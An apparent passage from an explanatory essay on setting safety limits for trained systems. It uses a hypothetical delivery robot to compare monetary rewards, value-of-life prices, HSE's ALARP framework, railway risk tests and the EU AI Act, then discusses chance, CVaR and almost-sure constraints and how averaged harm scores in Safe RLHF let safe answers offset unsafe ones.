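Knox and colleagues propose applying the same idea to self-driving cars, with money in place of points. The reward for a trip would be the change in expected net profit it causes, summed over everyone affected, including passengers, the manufacturer, pedestrians, nearby residents and the government. Because every outcome would be in the same currency, designers could add them without choosing weights by trial and error.

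Some of the prices already exist. Knox and colleagues were surprised by how easily they could express some non-financial outcomes in money, and their main example is the value of a statistical life. Governments also price travel time, based on what people would pay for a shorter journey.

Even a rough conversion to dollars can expose a bad reward function. In the intersection reward function that Knox and colleagues studied, a collision carries the same penalty as 200 seconds of delay. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, that penalty is about $1.10. A designer who had to write down that price would surely see that it is too low.

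Other outcomes are harder to price. A car that always stops halfway to the destination covers the same average distance as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but most passengers would prefer the second. How much they would pay for each depends on why they are traveling, since someone who urgently needs medicine loses more from a failed trip than someone buying a snack. Breaking traffic laws can lead to fines, lost time or prison, and there is no obvious way to weigh these against each other. Knox and colleagues present the financial reward as a possible solution but don't build one. They know of no earlier work that uses money as the training objective for driving, though researchers have used it for stock trading and tax collection.

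### Disputed prices

The official figures also differ enough to change which robot a city gets. At $1.33 to the pound, HSE's figure is about $2.7 million per death. Under the same assumptions, this prices a contact at 27 points and selects Fast instead of Steady. Including the costs to employers and the government would narrow the gap with the American figure, but probably not enough to select Steady.

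Experts also disagree within each country. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages. Its Federal Register notice (2026) cited the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had seen "no sound rationale" for the earlier approach. In Britain, the Transport Research Laboratory's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road* argues that official estimates of lost output are too low because they ignore how earnings grow over a career.

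Analysts can also choose between pricing deaths and pricing years of life, and *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* describes three measures in use. At £70,000 per healthy year and with no discounting, preventing the death of someone with 40 healthy years left is worth £2.8 million, compared with £700,000 for someone with ten. Pricing years of life would therefore put a much lower price on the harm from a robot that mostly endangers older pedestrians.

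Supporters of prices can answer that budgets involve the same disagreements but make them harder to see. The commission published its guidance, critics attacked it and a later commission reversed it. If the commission had instead chosen a stricter limit for children's products, critics would have had to work out the price themselves. This is a good argument that prices are more open, but it doesn't help an engineer choose between 27 points and 142.

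### When other people bear the harm

A worker who accepts a dangerous job gets a higher wage, but a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot may never have ordered anything. Knox and colleagues' reward would count the pedestrian's loss in full, but adding up gains and losses doesn't compensate anyone. In the example of the two cities, moving 0.001 of allowance to the first city means faster deliveries for its customers and a third more contacts for its pedestrians.

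Economists often reply that the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead. Pedestrians might reasonably ask whether they would actually be compensated. A city could make the robot's owner actually pay the price to each person the robot hits. That might be fair for a bruise, but it can't compensate someone who dies.

The official prices also apply only to small risks. As HM Treasury explains, they measure the value of small changes in risk, not the value of a life. If most of the contacts involve one blind man who lives next to the depot, the risk to him isn't small, and he may want far more than the standard price to accept it. An average budget wouldn't protect him either, since it doesn't depend on whom the robot hits.

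### Rewards that have no money value

The price of 142 points per contact depends on a reward point being worth $10. In many training tasks, points have no set value in money. For example, the characters that Roy and colleagues trained for video games earn points for reaching a goal. An engineer can still calculate a shadow price for such a task, but like a penalty weight, it changes with the reward units.

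Many driving rewards have this problem too. Knox and colleagues found that at least 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed used *reward shaping*, giving extra points for behavior that seems likely to help, such as staying near the center of the lane. Passengers want to arrive safely and on time, but wouldn't pay extra for a centered car. If an engineer loosens the collision budget and the car earns 50 more points, some of those points may come from better lane-keeping, so the shadow price doesn't show how much anyone benefits from the extra collisions. To get a meaningful price, the engineer would first have to separate the shaping points from the outcomes people value, then express those outcomes in money.

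## The case for a limit plus a duty to reduce risk further

A budget of 0.10 contacts per trip would let the delivery robot run Reckless, even though switching to Fast would prevent four in five contacts and reduce the reward by only about 5%. A penalty for each contact has the opposite weakness, because it would allow any number of contacts if the reward for deliveries were high enough. British safety regulators try to avoid both problems by setting a limit on risk and expecting companies to keep reducing the risk below it.

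### Three regions of risk

The limit comes from the tolerability of risk framework, which HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) applies to all kinds of workplace hazards. The framework divides risks into three regions. For risks of death, HSE sets the boundaries between them using a person's chance of being killed in a year.

| Region | Workers | Members of the public | What HSE expects |
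|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Make the activity safer or stop it, except in unusual cases |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, though the legal duty still applies |

A "tolerable" risk here is one that society lives with because it wants the benefits and trusts that somebody is controlling the risk, though some people may still object to it.

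The framework began with nuclear power. In 1987 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, which it did in February 1988. The 2001 document extended the approach to other industries. The limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers reflects international agreements and the activities that are hardest to control. HSE made the limit for members of the public ten times stricter because other people impose the risk on them. It justified the figure of one in a million by comparing it with the risks of ordinary life. A person's chance of dying in a given year, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100, and electricity kills roughly one person in a million each year.

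These figures are judgments, and HSE calls them guidelines. They are also loose. In 1999–2000 the death rate was 1 in 21,438 for construction workers and 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing). HSE writes that the upper limits "rarely bite", so the duty to reduce risk further usually determines how much risk must be reduced.

HSE describes the design as combining three tests that regulators had often used separately. An equity test sets the same maximum risk for everyone, whatever the benefits. A utility test compares the cost of each safety measure with the harm it prevents. A technology test requires the best available controls, and applied alone it would require furniture factories to be as clean as pharmaceutical plants. In HSE's framework, equity sets the upper limit, as a budget would, and utility governs most decisions below it, as a price would.

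To apply these regions to the delivery robot, suppose a fleet makes a million trips a year in a town of 100,000 equally exposed people, and that one contact in 10,000 is again fatal. Reckless would cause 100,000 contacts and 10 deaths a year, giving each resident an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, which is exactly HSE's limit for the public. Slow would cause one death every ten years, an annual risk of 1 in a million. The tolerable region for this fleet therefore runs from 0.001 to 0.10 contacts per trip, and Steady and Fast both fall inside it. A real regulator would probably set a lower ceiling, because the published limit covers a person's risk from all such hazards together and the robots shouldn't account for all of it.

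### How disproportionate is "grossly"?

The legal test for the duty comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner killed when a mine roadway collapsed. The mine's owner had to take precautions so far as was "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith explained that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. The owner could leave out a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two. An owner therefore has to adopt a precaution even if the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the benefit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* treats "ALARP" and "so far as is reasonably practicable" as interchangeable outside formal documents.

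HSE states in its principles for cost–benefit analysis that it has no algorithm for deciding how large a disproportion must be to count as gross, and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors to consider. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave the Sizewell B inquiry. For risks to workers, a company should accept costs of up to 3 times the benefit. For risks to the public, the factor is 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high. By these figures, a measure that would prevent £1 million worth of harm to workers is compulsory if it costs £2.5 million but not if it costs £4 million. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) ignores whether the company can afford the measure.

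Inspectors start from "relevant good practice", meaning the controls that an industry already recognizes as suitable for a hazard, and often nobody calculates anything. HSE accepts cost–benefit analysis where good practice is missing or out of date, but a company can't rely on such an analysis alone or use it to undermine existing standards.

### ALARP for the delivery robot

Engineers can write ALARP as a rule for choosing between trained policies. The rule needs a ceiling $d_{\max}$ on cost, a value $v$ for avoiding one unit of cost, and a disproportion factor $F$.

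1. Discard every policy whose cost is above $d_{\max}$.
2. Start with the remaining policy that earns the most reward, and call it $\pi$.
3. Compare it with the next safer policy, $\pi'$, and switch if

$$\frac{J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi')}{J_c(\pi) - J_c(\pi')} \;\le\; F\,v$$

4. Repeat step 3 until the next switch fails the test.

The fraction is the reward given up per contact avoided. Suppose the ceiling is 0.10 contacts per trip, avoiding a contact is worth 20 points and the factor is 10. All four policies are within the ceiling, and the engineers must keep switching to policies with fewer contacts as long as each switch gives up no more than 200 points per contact avoided.

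| Switch | Reward given up per trip | Contacts avoided per trip | Reward given up per contact avoided | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless to Fast | 0.5 | 0.08 | 6.25 | Yes |
| Fast to Steady | 1.0 | 0.015 | 67 | Yes |
| Steady to Slow | 2.0 | 0.004 | 500 | No |

The same ceiling and the same value lead to different robots if the engineers use only one of them.

| Rule | Policy chosen | Contacts per 1,000 trips | Reward per trip |
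|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 0.10 only | Reckless | 100 | 9.5 |
| Price of 20 points only | Fast | 20 | 9.0 |
| ALARP with a factor of 10 | Steady | 5 | 8.0 |

The engineers have to compare policies one step at a time. Going from Reckless to Slow loses an average of only 35 points per contact avoided, but that average is low because the early reductions lose few points. The last reduction loses 500.

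With a fixed factor and these policies, the rule gives the same answer as training with a penalty weight of 200 and rejecting any policy above the ceiling. An engineer who knows the value and the factor therefore doesn't need to search for a weight.

The result depends on the factor. Any factor between about 3.3 and 25 selects Steady, but HSE's factor of 3 for workers would select Fast. The factor may also change with the level of risk. According to the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the nuclear industry has in practice used a factor of 10 at the upper safety level and 1 at the lower one. For the robot, that would mean a factor of 10 at 0.10 contacts per trip and 1 at 0.001. If the factor falls in a straight line between those points, it is about 2.7 at Fast's contact rate, so the company has to give up at most 55 points per contact and can keep Fast. If the factor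 instead falls by the same amount for each tenfold drop in contacts, it is about 6.9 at Fast's rate, so the company has to give up up to 137 points per contact and must switch to Steady.

### Comparison with existing systems and natural death rates

European railway engineers have two well-known alternatives to ALARP, and the railway safety standard EN 50126 has described all three. One is the French test GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent system already in service. A new train may therefore be worse on one hazard if it makes up for this on others.

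The German test is *minimum endogenous mortality*, or MEM. It starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, that of children aged about 5 to 15. The standard puts that rate at 2 in 10,000 per year. A new system may add at most a twentieth of this, or 1 in 100,000 per year, on the reasoning that a person may be exposed to about 20 technical systems.

Both tests produce a budget without requiring a price. If bicycle couriers now hit somebody on one trip in 100, GAMAB gives the robot a budget of 0.01 contacts per trip. MEM happens to give the same figure under the assumptions used for the town, where a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year means one death, which corresponds to 10,000 contacts in a million trips. Of the four policies, Steady earns the most within that budget.

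GAMAB is probably the easiest of these rules to explain to the public, but it makes the existing system the standard, however bad that system is. If the couriers hit somebody on one trip in ten, Reckless would pass. GAMAB also can't be applied to a system with no predecessor. MEM can, but it allows the same added risk whether the system delivers medicine or advertising leaflets. Neither test requires a company that has met its budget to take a cheap further precaution, but ALARP does.

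### Whether Article 9 of the EU AI Act amounts to ALARP

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes a similar duty for some learned systems. Article 9 requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to manage the risks those systems pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and must judge the remaining risk "acceptable". They must also test the systems against thresholds they define in advance, but the Article sets no numerical limit.

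Lawyers disagree about whether companies may take cost into account. The words "technically feasible" suggest that they may not. Asquith made a similar distinction in *Edwards* when he called "reasonably practicable" narrower than "physically possible". European medical device law is a precedent for this strict reading. It required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and the 2012 European edition of the risk management standard ISO 14971 warned that ALARP did not meet this requirement because it let them consider cost.

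Other parts of Article 9 point towards ALARP. The article covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce through design, development or technical information, and it refers to an "appropriate balance" in applying the measures. Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino argued in 2023 that the European Commission's draft, which used the phrase "as far as possible", would be unworkable if courts read it narrowly. They preferred the European Parliament's version, under which companies would judge acceptability "reasonably". The final text replaced "possible" with "technically feasible" but omitted the Parliament's "reasonably" from the judgment of acceptability.

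The strict reading is hard to apply to the delivery robot. Slow is technically feasible, but so is an even slower robot, so a company could never stop reducing the speed. Some weighing of costs seems unavoidable. But Article 9 has no equivalent of gross disproportion, which tilts the weighing towards safety, or of HSE's upper limit. It is closer to an unspecified duty to reduce risk than to ALARP as British regulators apply it.

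Article 9 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws.

### ALARP still needs a price

Economists can fairly object that ALARP still requires putting a value on harm. The example uses a value of 20 points and multiplies it by 10, so any dispute about that value carries over. With the same factor of 10, using the British value of 27 points per contact leads to choosing Steady, while using the American value of 142 leads to choosing Slow.

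The multiplication is open to criticism too. If preventing a contact is worth 20 points, a company that gives up 200 points to prevent one contact might have prevented ten elsewhere with the same resources. The legal basis for the factor is also weaker than its long use suggests. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim that predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. In 2011 Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law.

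The UK government's review found the case law inconsistent and recommended that companies take measures proportionate to the risk, which would end the requirement for gross disproportion. Nail (2025) writes in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that the law firm Burges Salmon had proposed substantively the same test. In March 2026 the UK government promised legislation to clarify proportionality, after a consultation meant to ensure that the change wouldn't reduce protection. It also appointed a panel to examine tolerable risk in the nuclear industry and report by June 2026, but ruled out changing HSE's figures for other sectors. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that clarifications on how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

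Supporters of ALARP have two good replies. First, the factor compensates for biased estimates, because the company usually estimates both the cost and the benefit of a precaution, and it gains from overstating the cost and understating the benefit. Second, the ceiling isn't a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. Suppose the robot's owner wins a contract that raises the reward for Reckless to 30 points per trip. Even with 200 points deducted per contact, Reckless scores 10 and beats Steady's 7, so it would be chosen if the penalty were the only safeguard. A ceiling of 0.05 would rule it out however much the contract paid.

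### Nobody can check the endpoint by counting

A town can check a budget by counting contacts. To check ALARP, it also has to know about safer policies that the company could have used, and the company may never have trained them. Suppose the factor is 5, so the company must give up as much as 100 points per contact avoided. If it has trained only Fast and Slow, it can keep Fast by showing that switching to Slow would give up 158 points per contact avoided. If it had also trained Steady, it would have to switch to Steady, because that would give up only 67.

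The published ceiling doesn't help much either. A resident who read only "no more than 0.10" would expect twenty times as many contacts as Steady causes. ALARP is therefore less informative to people outside the project than a budget of 0.005, unless the company also publishes the level it reached and why it stopped there.

The endpoint also moves as training methods improve. If a new method produced a policy that earned 8.0 points with 0.003 contacts per trip, a company running Steady would have to adopt it or show that the cost was grossly disproportionate. Supporters consider this a strength, since a company with a budget of 0.005 could ignore the improvement. Critics in the nuclear industry call it a ratchet, and they have examples. ONR has a lower target of 0.02 millisieverts of radiation a year for a person outside a nuclear site, which comes from dividing HSE's one-in-a-million annual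 risk of death by a 5% risk of death per sievert. This is a quarter of the dose from a transatlantic flight and less than a hundredth of the average British annual dose from all sources.

Inspectors are only supposed to use this target to decide when to stop pressing for further reductions. But the UK government's review found that companies and regulators treated such figures as goals. In 2006 the regulator lowered some of them because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had barely changed. During the British assessment of one reactor design, the developer added expensive filters that cut emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. The review attributes this partly to companies that would rather pay for a precaution than argue with an inspector. The Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue, and saved about £94 million on earthquake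 protection for one facility.

American regulators may go further and drop the duty altogether. For 50 years nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories have had to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", which ONR considers broadly equivalent to ALARP. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed ending this requirement while keeping the dose limits. A "graded approach" with specific required actions would replace it. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, that the principle was a fair idea but had forced companies into ever stricter measures, and that the word "reasonable" was ambiguous.

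The British review favoured keeping the duty, but recommended that regulators presume a risk is ALARP once it reaches the broadly acceptable level, unless there are strong reasons to think otherwise. It considered and rejected a fixed dose below which a company could stop automatically. For the robot, a company running Slow could normally stop looking for improvements under this presumption. That seems sensible, since it gives the duty an endpoint that outsiders can measure and still requires companies whose robots often hit people to keep looking for improvements.

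### Harm spread over a population

HSE's main figures describe the risk to one person, so they don't depend on how many people face it. If robots exposed each of 60 million people to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year, they would kill about 6,000 people a year without exceeding the limit for anyone.

Averages can also hide people at much higher risk. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in Britain, a risk within the broadly acceptable region. But some tenants, often young, faced a much higher risk because their landlords had skipped cheap safety checks. HSE took enforcement action despite the low average.

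HSE has a separate criterion for disasters. It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from studies of the industrial sites on Canvey Island, where ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations. The criterion also wouldn't cover the 6,000 deaths, because the robots would kill people one at a time.

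The duty to reduce risk covers these deaths better than the limits do, because every avoided contact counts, whoever benefits. Switching the national fleet from Reckless to Steady would prevent 5,700 of the 6,000 deaths and lose 1.5 points per trip, and ALARP would require the switch. The duty helps less with rare failures that affect many robots at once. If the whole fleet runs the same policy, a faulty update could make every robot dangerous on the same day, and four years of contact counts might give no warning.

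## The case for limits on single episodes instead of averages

A limit on the average does not restrict how the harm is spread over episodes. One robot could meet the usual Safety Gym budget, an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, by spending 25 steps in hazard zones in every episode. Another could meet it by avoiding hazards completely in 97.5% of episodes and spending every step of the remaining 2.5% in hazard zones. Some researchers therefore want to limit the cost of single episodes, arguing that an average guarantees less than most readers assume.

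### How bad an episode can be under an average budget

A budget does restrict how common very bad episodes can be. Let $C$ be the total cost of an episode, which is never negative, and let $a$ be any positive level of cost. Every episode that reaches $a$ adds at least $a$ to the sum behind the average, and every other episode adds at least zero. With an average budget of $d$, this gives

$$a \cdot \Pr(C \ge a) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[C] \;\le\; d \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Pr(C \ge a) \le \frac{d}{a}$$

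By *Markov's inequality*, if the average cost is within a budget of 25, at most half of the episodes can reach a cost of 50, at most 10% can reach 250 and at most 2.5% can reach 1,000. Erratic reaches the last of these limits exactly, so the average alone can't guarantee a lower one.

A budget on the average barely limits how often single episodes can go slightly over it. A third robot, Marginal, has 26 unsafe steps in about 96% of its episodes and none in the others. Its average is 25, so it meets the budget even though nearly every episode exceeds it.

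### Rain forecasts and 100-year floods

A reader could take "2.5% unsafe" to mean 2.5% of every episode, as with Even, or 2.5% of episodes, as with Erratic. Weather forecasts have the same ambiguity. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in five cities what that phrase meant. Forecasters mean that three in ten days with conditions like today's are followed by rain. New York was the only city where most people gave that answer. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, people preferred the answer that it would rain for 30% of the time, followed by the answer that it would rain over 30% of the area.

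A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. If years are independent, a house exposed to such floods has a 26% chance of at least one during a 30-year mortgage, but the name suggests one flood per century, with a long safe period after each. "One contact in 200 trips" could mislead people in the same way. If trips are independent and have at most one contact each, the delivery robot has a 37% chance of making 200 trips without a contact and a 26% chance of having two or more.

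Clearer wording would help with both problems. A city could make clear what the number counts by publishing "on average, no more than 5 in every 1,000 trips involve a contact". But clearer wording can't add a guarantee that the budget doesn't provide.

### Switching between policies

For a budget of 0.01 contacts per trip, the delivery robot's best mixture uses Fast on one trip in three and Steady on the others. The Fast trips have a contact rate of 0.02, twice the budget.

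If the company picks the Fast trips at random, it spreads the risk evenly. But suppose a third of all trips go to one neighborhood. The company could run Fast on every trip there and Steady everywhere else. The average would still be 0.01, but people in that neighborhood would always face twice the published rate. A city could prevent this by requiring the policy used on each trip to have a contact rate of at most 0.01. The company would then have to run Steady on every trip, and its reward would fall from 8.33 to 8.0 points per trip.

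### Three stricter limits

Researchers have proposed three main alternatives to the average. A *chance constraint* limits how often an episode's cost goes above a stated level. A limit on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) caps the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. An *almost-sure limit* applies to every episode, apart from outcomes with zero probability. A regulator can use these measures to distinguish the three robots, which have the same average cost.

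| Robot | Average cost | Episodes above 25 | Average of worst 10% | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 25 | 0% | 25 | 25 |
| Marginal | 25 | 96% | 26 | 26 |
| Erratic | 25 | 2.5% | 250 | 1,000 |

A chance constraint requires $\Pr(C > b) \le \delta$ for some level $b$ and probability $\delta$. A regulator who allowed 5% of episodes to exceed 25 would approve Erratic and reject Marginal. The regulator would know how often the robot goes over the limit but not by how much.

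Chance constraints are also hard to train for. Wachi and colleagues found that most researchers avoid solving them directly and rely on approximations or extra assumptions. One approximation is to train the system to keep the average number of unsafe events per episode no higher than the permitted probability, which is safe but may be stricter than necessary.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, offer another method. They let the policy see the cost it has run up so far, and they penalize only episodes that exceed the limit $b$, by a weight $w$ times the episode's whole cost. Let $R$ be the best average reward without any limit and $R_b$ the best when every episode stays within $b$. A policy that never exceeds $b$ pays no penalty, so it can score $R_b$. The best policy must score at least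 that much, and its reward before penalties is at most $R$, so its average penalty is at most $R - R_b$. Each episode over the limit incurs a penalty of more than $wb$. Therefore

$$\Pr(C > b) \;\le\; \frac{R - R_b}{w\,b}$$

If $R$ is 27, $R_b$ is 2 and the limit is 25, a weight of 100 keeps at least 99% of episodes within the limit. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can work out a safe weight in advance. But engineers still need to know or estimate both rewards, and the weight may make the policy more cautious than the constraint requires.

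To estimate conditional value at risk (CVaR) for the worst 10% of episodes, an engineer runs 100 episodes and averages the ten with the highest cost. A limit of 25 on this figure would rule out both Marginal and Erratic. It would also keep the overall average at or below 25 and ensure that at most 10% of episodes exceed 25, so a regulator learns more from it than from the same limit on the average or the corresponding chance constraint.

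The share of worst episodes used to set the limit has to suit the harm. If the delivery robot has a single contact on one trip in 200, its worst 10% of trips average 0.05 contacts. The average is the same if it has five contacts on one trip in 1,000. Only a much smaller share, such as the worst 0.1%, distinguishes the two cases, with averages of 1 and 5. An engineer would then need 10,000 trips for that share to contain ten.

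Training to a CVaR limit also depends on good estimates of rare costs. Kim and Oh (2023), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, write that two earlier CVaR methods produced fewer violations than methods that limit the average, but that sampling-based estimates can get worse in complex environments. Regulators should also check how CVaR is defined, because Jiang and colleagues use the name for the average amount by which episodes exceed the limit, which is about 24 for Erratic, not 250.

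An **almost-sure limit** requires $\Pr(C \le b) = 1$. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min et al., 2021) compares it with an average limit in a simple task. One action earns a point and causes one unit of damage, and the other ends the episode. Under an average limit of 5, the best policy that doesn't keep count takes the damaging action with probability 5/6 each time. About a third of its episodes have more than 5 units of damage, and about one in 40 has at least 20. Under an almost-sure limit of 5, the best policy takes the damaging action five times and then ends the episode. Both policies earn 5 points on average, so the stricter guarantee doesn't reduce the average reward here, but it does require the policy to keep count of the damage.

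Almost-sure limits reduce reward in most tasks, as Wachi and colleagues point out. A limit of zero contacts would keep the delivery robot parked. A limit of one contact per trip is easier to meet, because the robot could stop for good after its first contact, provided nobody can collide with it once it has stopped. But Reckless could follow this rule and still hit someone on up to one trip in ten, since an almost-sure limit restricts the worst that can happen on a trip but not how often it happens.

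The guarantee also requires knowing everything that could happen after each action. Castellano and colleagues show that, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, it's enough to sample each action in each state

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\mu}\,\log\frac{2S^2A}{\delta}$$

times, where $\mu$ is the probability of the rarest possible outcome and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of missing one. They consider this efficient, because the engineer only has to find out which outcomes are possible, not how likely each one is. But with 1,000 states, 10 actions, a rarest outcome of 1 in 10,000 and 99% confidence, $N$ is about 214,000, or over 2 billion samples in total. That may be feasible in a fast simulator, but not on a street.

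### Episode costs after training to an average

Erratic is an invented, extreme example, but trained robots can have a similar problem. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, trained simulated robots with a budget of 25 and ran each finished policy for 100 episodes. On three navigation tasks, the worst 10% of episodes had an average cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. The table shows some of their results, including two from other tasks. In PointGoal1 a robot moves to a series of goals, in PointPush1 it pushes a box, and in Ant a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit. SAC is another standard training algorithm.

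| Task | Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | Average of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | Constrained Policy Optimization | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointPush1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| Ant | SAC-Lagrangian | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

Most of the navigation policies also exceeded the average budget, so they are evidence that training missed the target, not that the target was wrong. Constrained Policy Optimization on PointGoal1 and SAC-Lagrangian on PointPush1 are better evidence for the critics, because both met the average budget and still had very bad episodes. But neither robot did much of its task. The Ant result shows that training to an average can also keep the worst episodes safe.

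Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of constraint on the navigation tasks, including CVaR and a version in which the policy tracks its remaining budget. On PointGoal1, reward fell towards zero as they tightened the constraints, while the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes stayed above about 130. The running tasks were much easier. On HalfCheetah, a method that penalizes the predicted tail cost reduced the cost of the worst 10% to zero with a reward of 2,868, and a variant that penalized only the predicted average did just as well. In single training runs, setting a lower average budget sometimes worked too. With a budget of 10 instead of 25, SAC-Lagrangian had no cost in its worst 10% of HalfCheetah episodes, although its reward was only 1,693.

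These results suggest that the tail is controllable when a robot can often finish an episode both safely and with high reward. In the running tasks, it can usually do so by staying under the speed limit. In navigation, hazards may lie where the robot has to go. The evidence is only a correlation, since every success was on a running task.

Another experiment varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run for each number. With one hazard, 90% of episodes stayed within the cost budget of 25, and the worst 10% averaged 41. With two, 94% stayed within budget, but the worst 10% averaged 116. A regulator who checked only how often the robot went over budget would have preferred the two-hazard policy, even though its worst episodes went much further over.

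### Language models that offset unsafe answers

Averages can hide even more in language models, because some of their safety scores are negative. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which uses one scoring model for helpfulness and another for harm. A harm score above zero means an answer is unsafe. The language model learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score at or below zero.

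A limit on average cost lets very safe answers make up for unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In their example, a model gives two answers with harm scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though its second answer is unsafe. Markov's inequality, which uses the average to bound the chance of a high cost, doesn't apply here because these costs can be negative.

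The problem also appeared in training. Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was below zero even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit didn't make it safer. Their method, *rectified policy optimization* (RePO), counts every safe answer as zero, so safe answers can't offset unsafe ones. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two small language models.

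| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness score | Average harm score | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% |

All four models met the average limit easily, yet Llama gave an unsafe answer almost one time in four after Safe RLHF. RePO also lowered the average harm score, especially for Llama, so no longer letting safe answers offset unsafe ones may not explain the whole improvement. The Alpaca comparison is cleaner because the average scores are close, and the share of unsafe answers still fell from 9.4% to 3.9%. RePO didn't achieve its stated aim of making every answer safe. When GPT-4 judged answers to a mostly different set of prompts, it rated only 72% of Alpaca's answers as safe after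 RePO, compared with 51% after Safe RLHF.

Later methods deal with offsetting to different degrees. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) test the trained model on held-out prompts and release it only if they can be confident that its average harm score is within the limit. This makes the average more trustworthy, but safe answers can still offset unsafe ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) penalizes only answers above a harm threshold. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses CVaR to focus training on the worst fraction of answers.

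In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the whole range of a new model's harm scores with those of a reference model. They rank each model's scores from lowest to highest and add up the gaps at the ranks where the new model is less harmful. Developers can give more weight to the most harmful answers. The sum leaves out the ranks where the new model is more harmful, so a good total doesn't prove that it is safer at every rank.

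A simpler remedy for people outside the project would be to score each answer 1 if it is unsafe and 0 otherwise, as Safety Gym does by default for robots. A budget of 0.05 would then allow at most 5% of answers to be unsafe, and no answer could offset another. But a rude reply would count as much as instructions for a poison, unless the developers set separate budgets for them.

### What averages tell a city

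If a fleet makes 10,000 trips a day, a budget of 0.005 contacts per trip allows an average of 50 contacts a day, or more than 18,000 a year. To bring the average down to one contact a day, the city would need a budget of 0.0001 per trip.

Critics can use this example to show how little a per-trip figure means to residents, but supporters of averages can use it too, because the whole fleet's contacts affect the city. Multiplying the average by the number of trips gives the expected total more simply than any chance constraint or CVaR limit does. If trips are independent and have at most one contact each, about 95% of days will have between 36 and 64 contacts.

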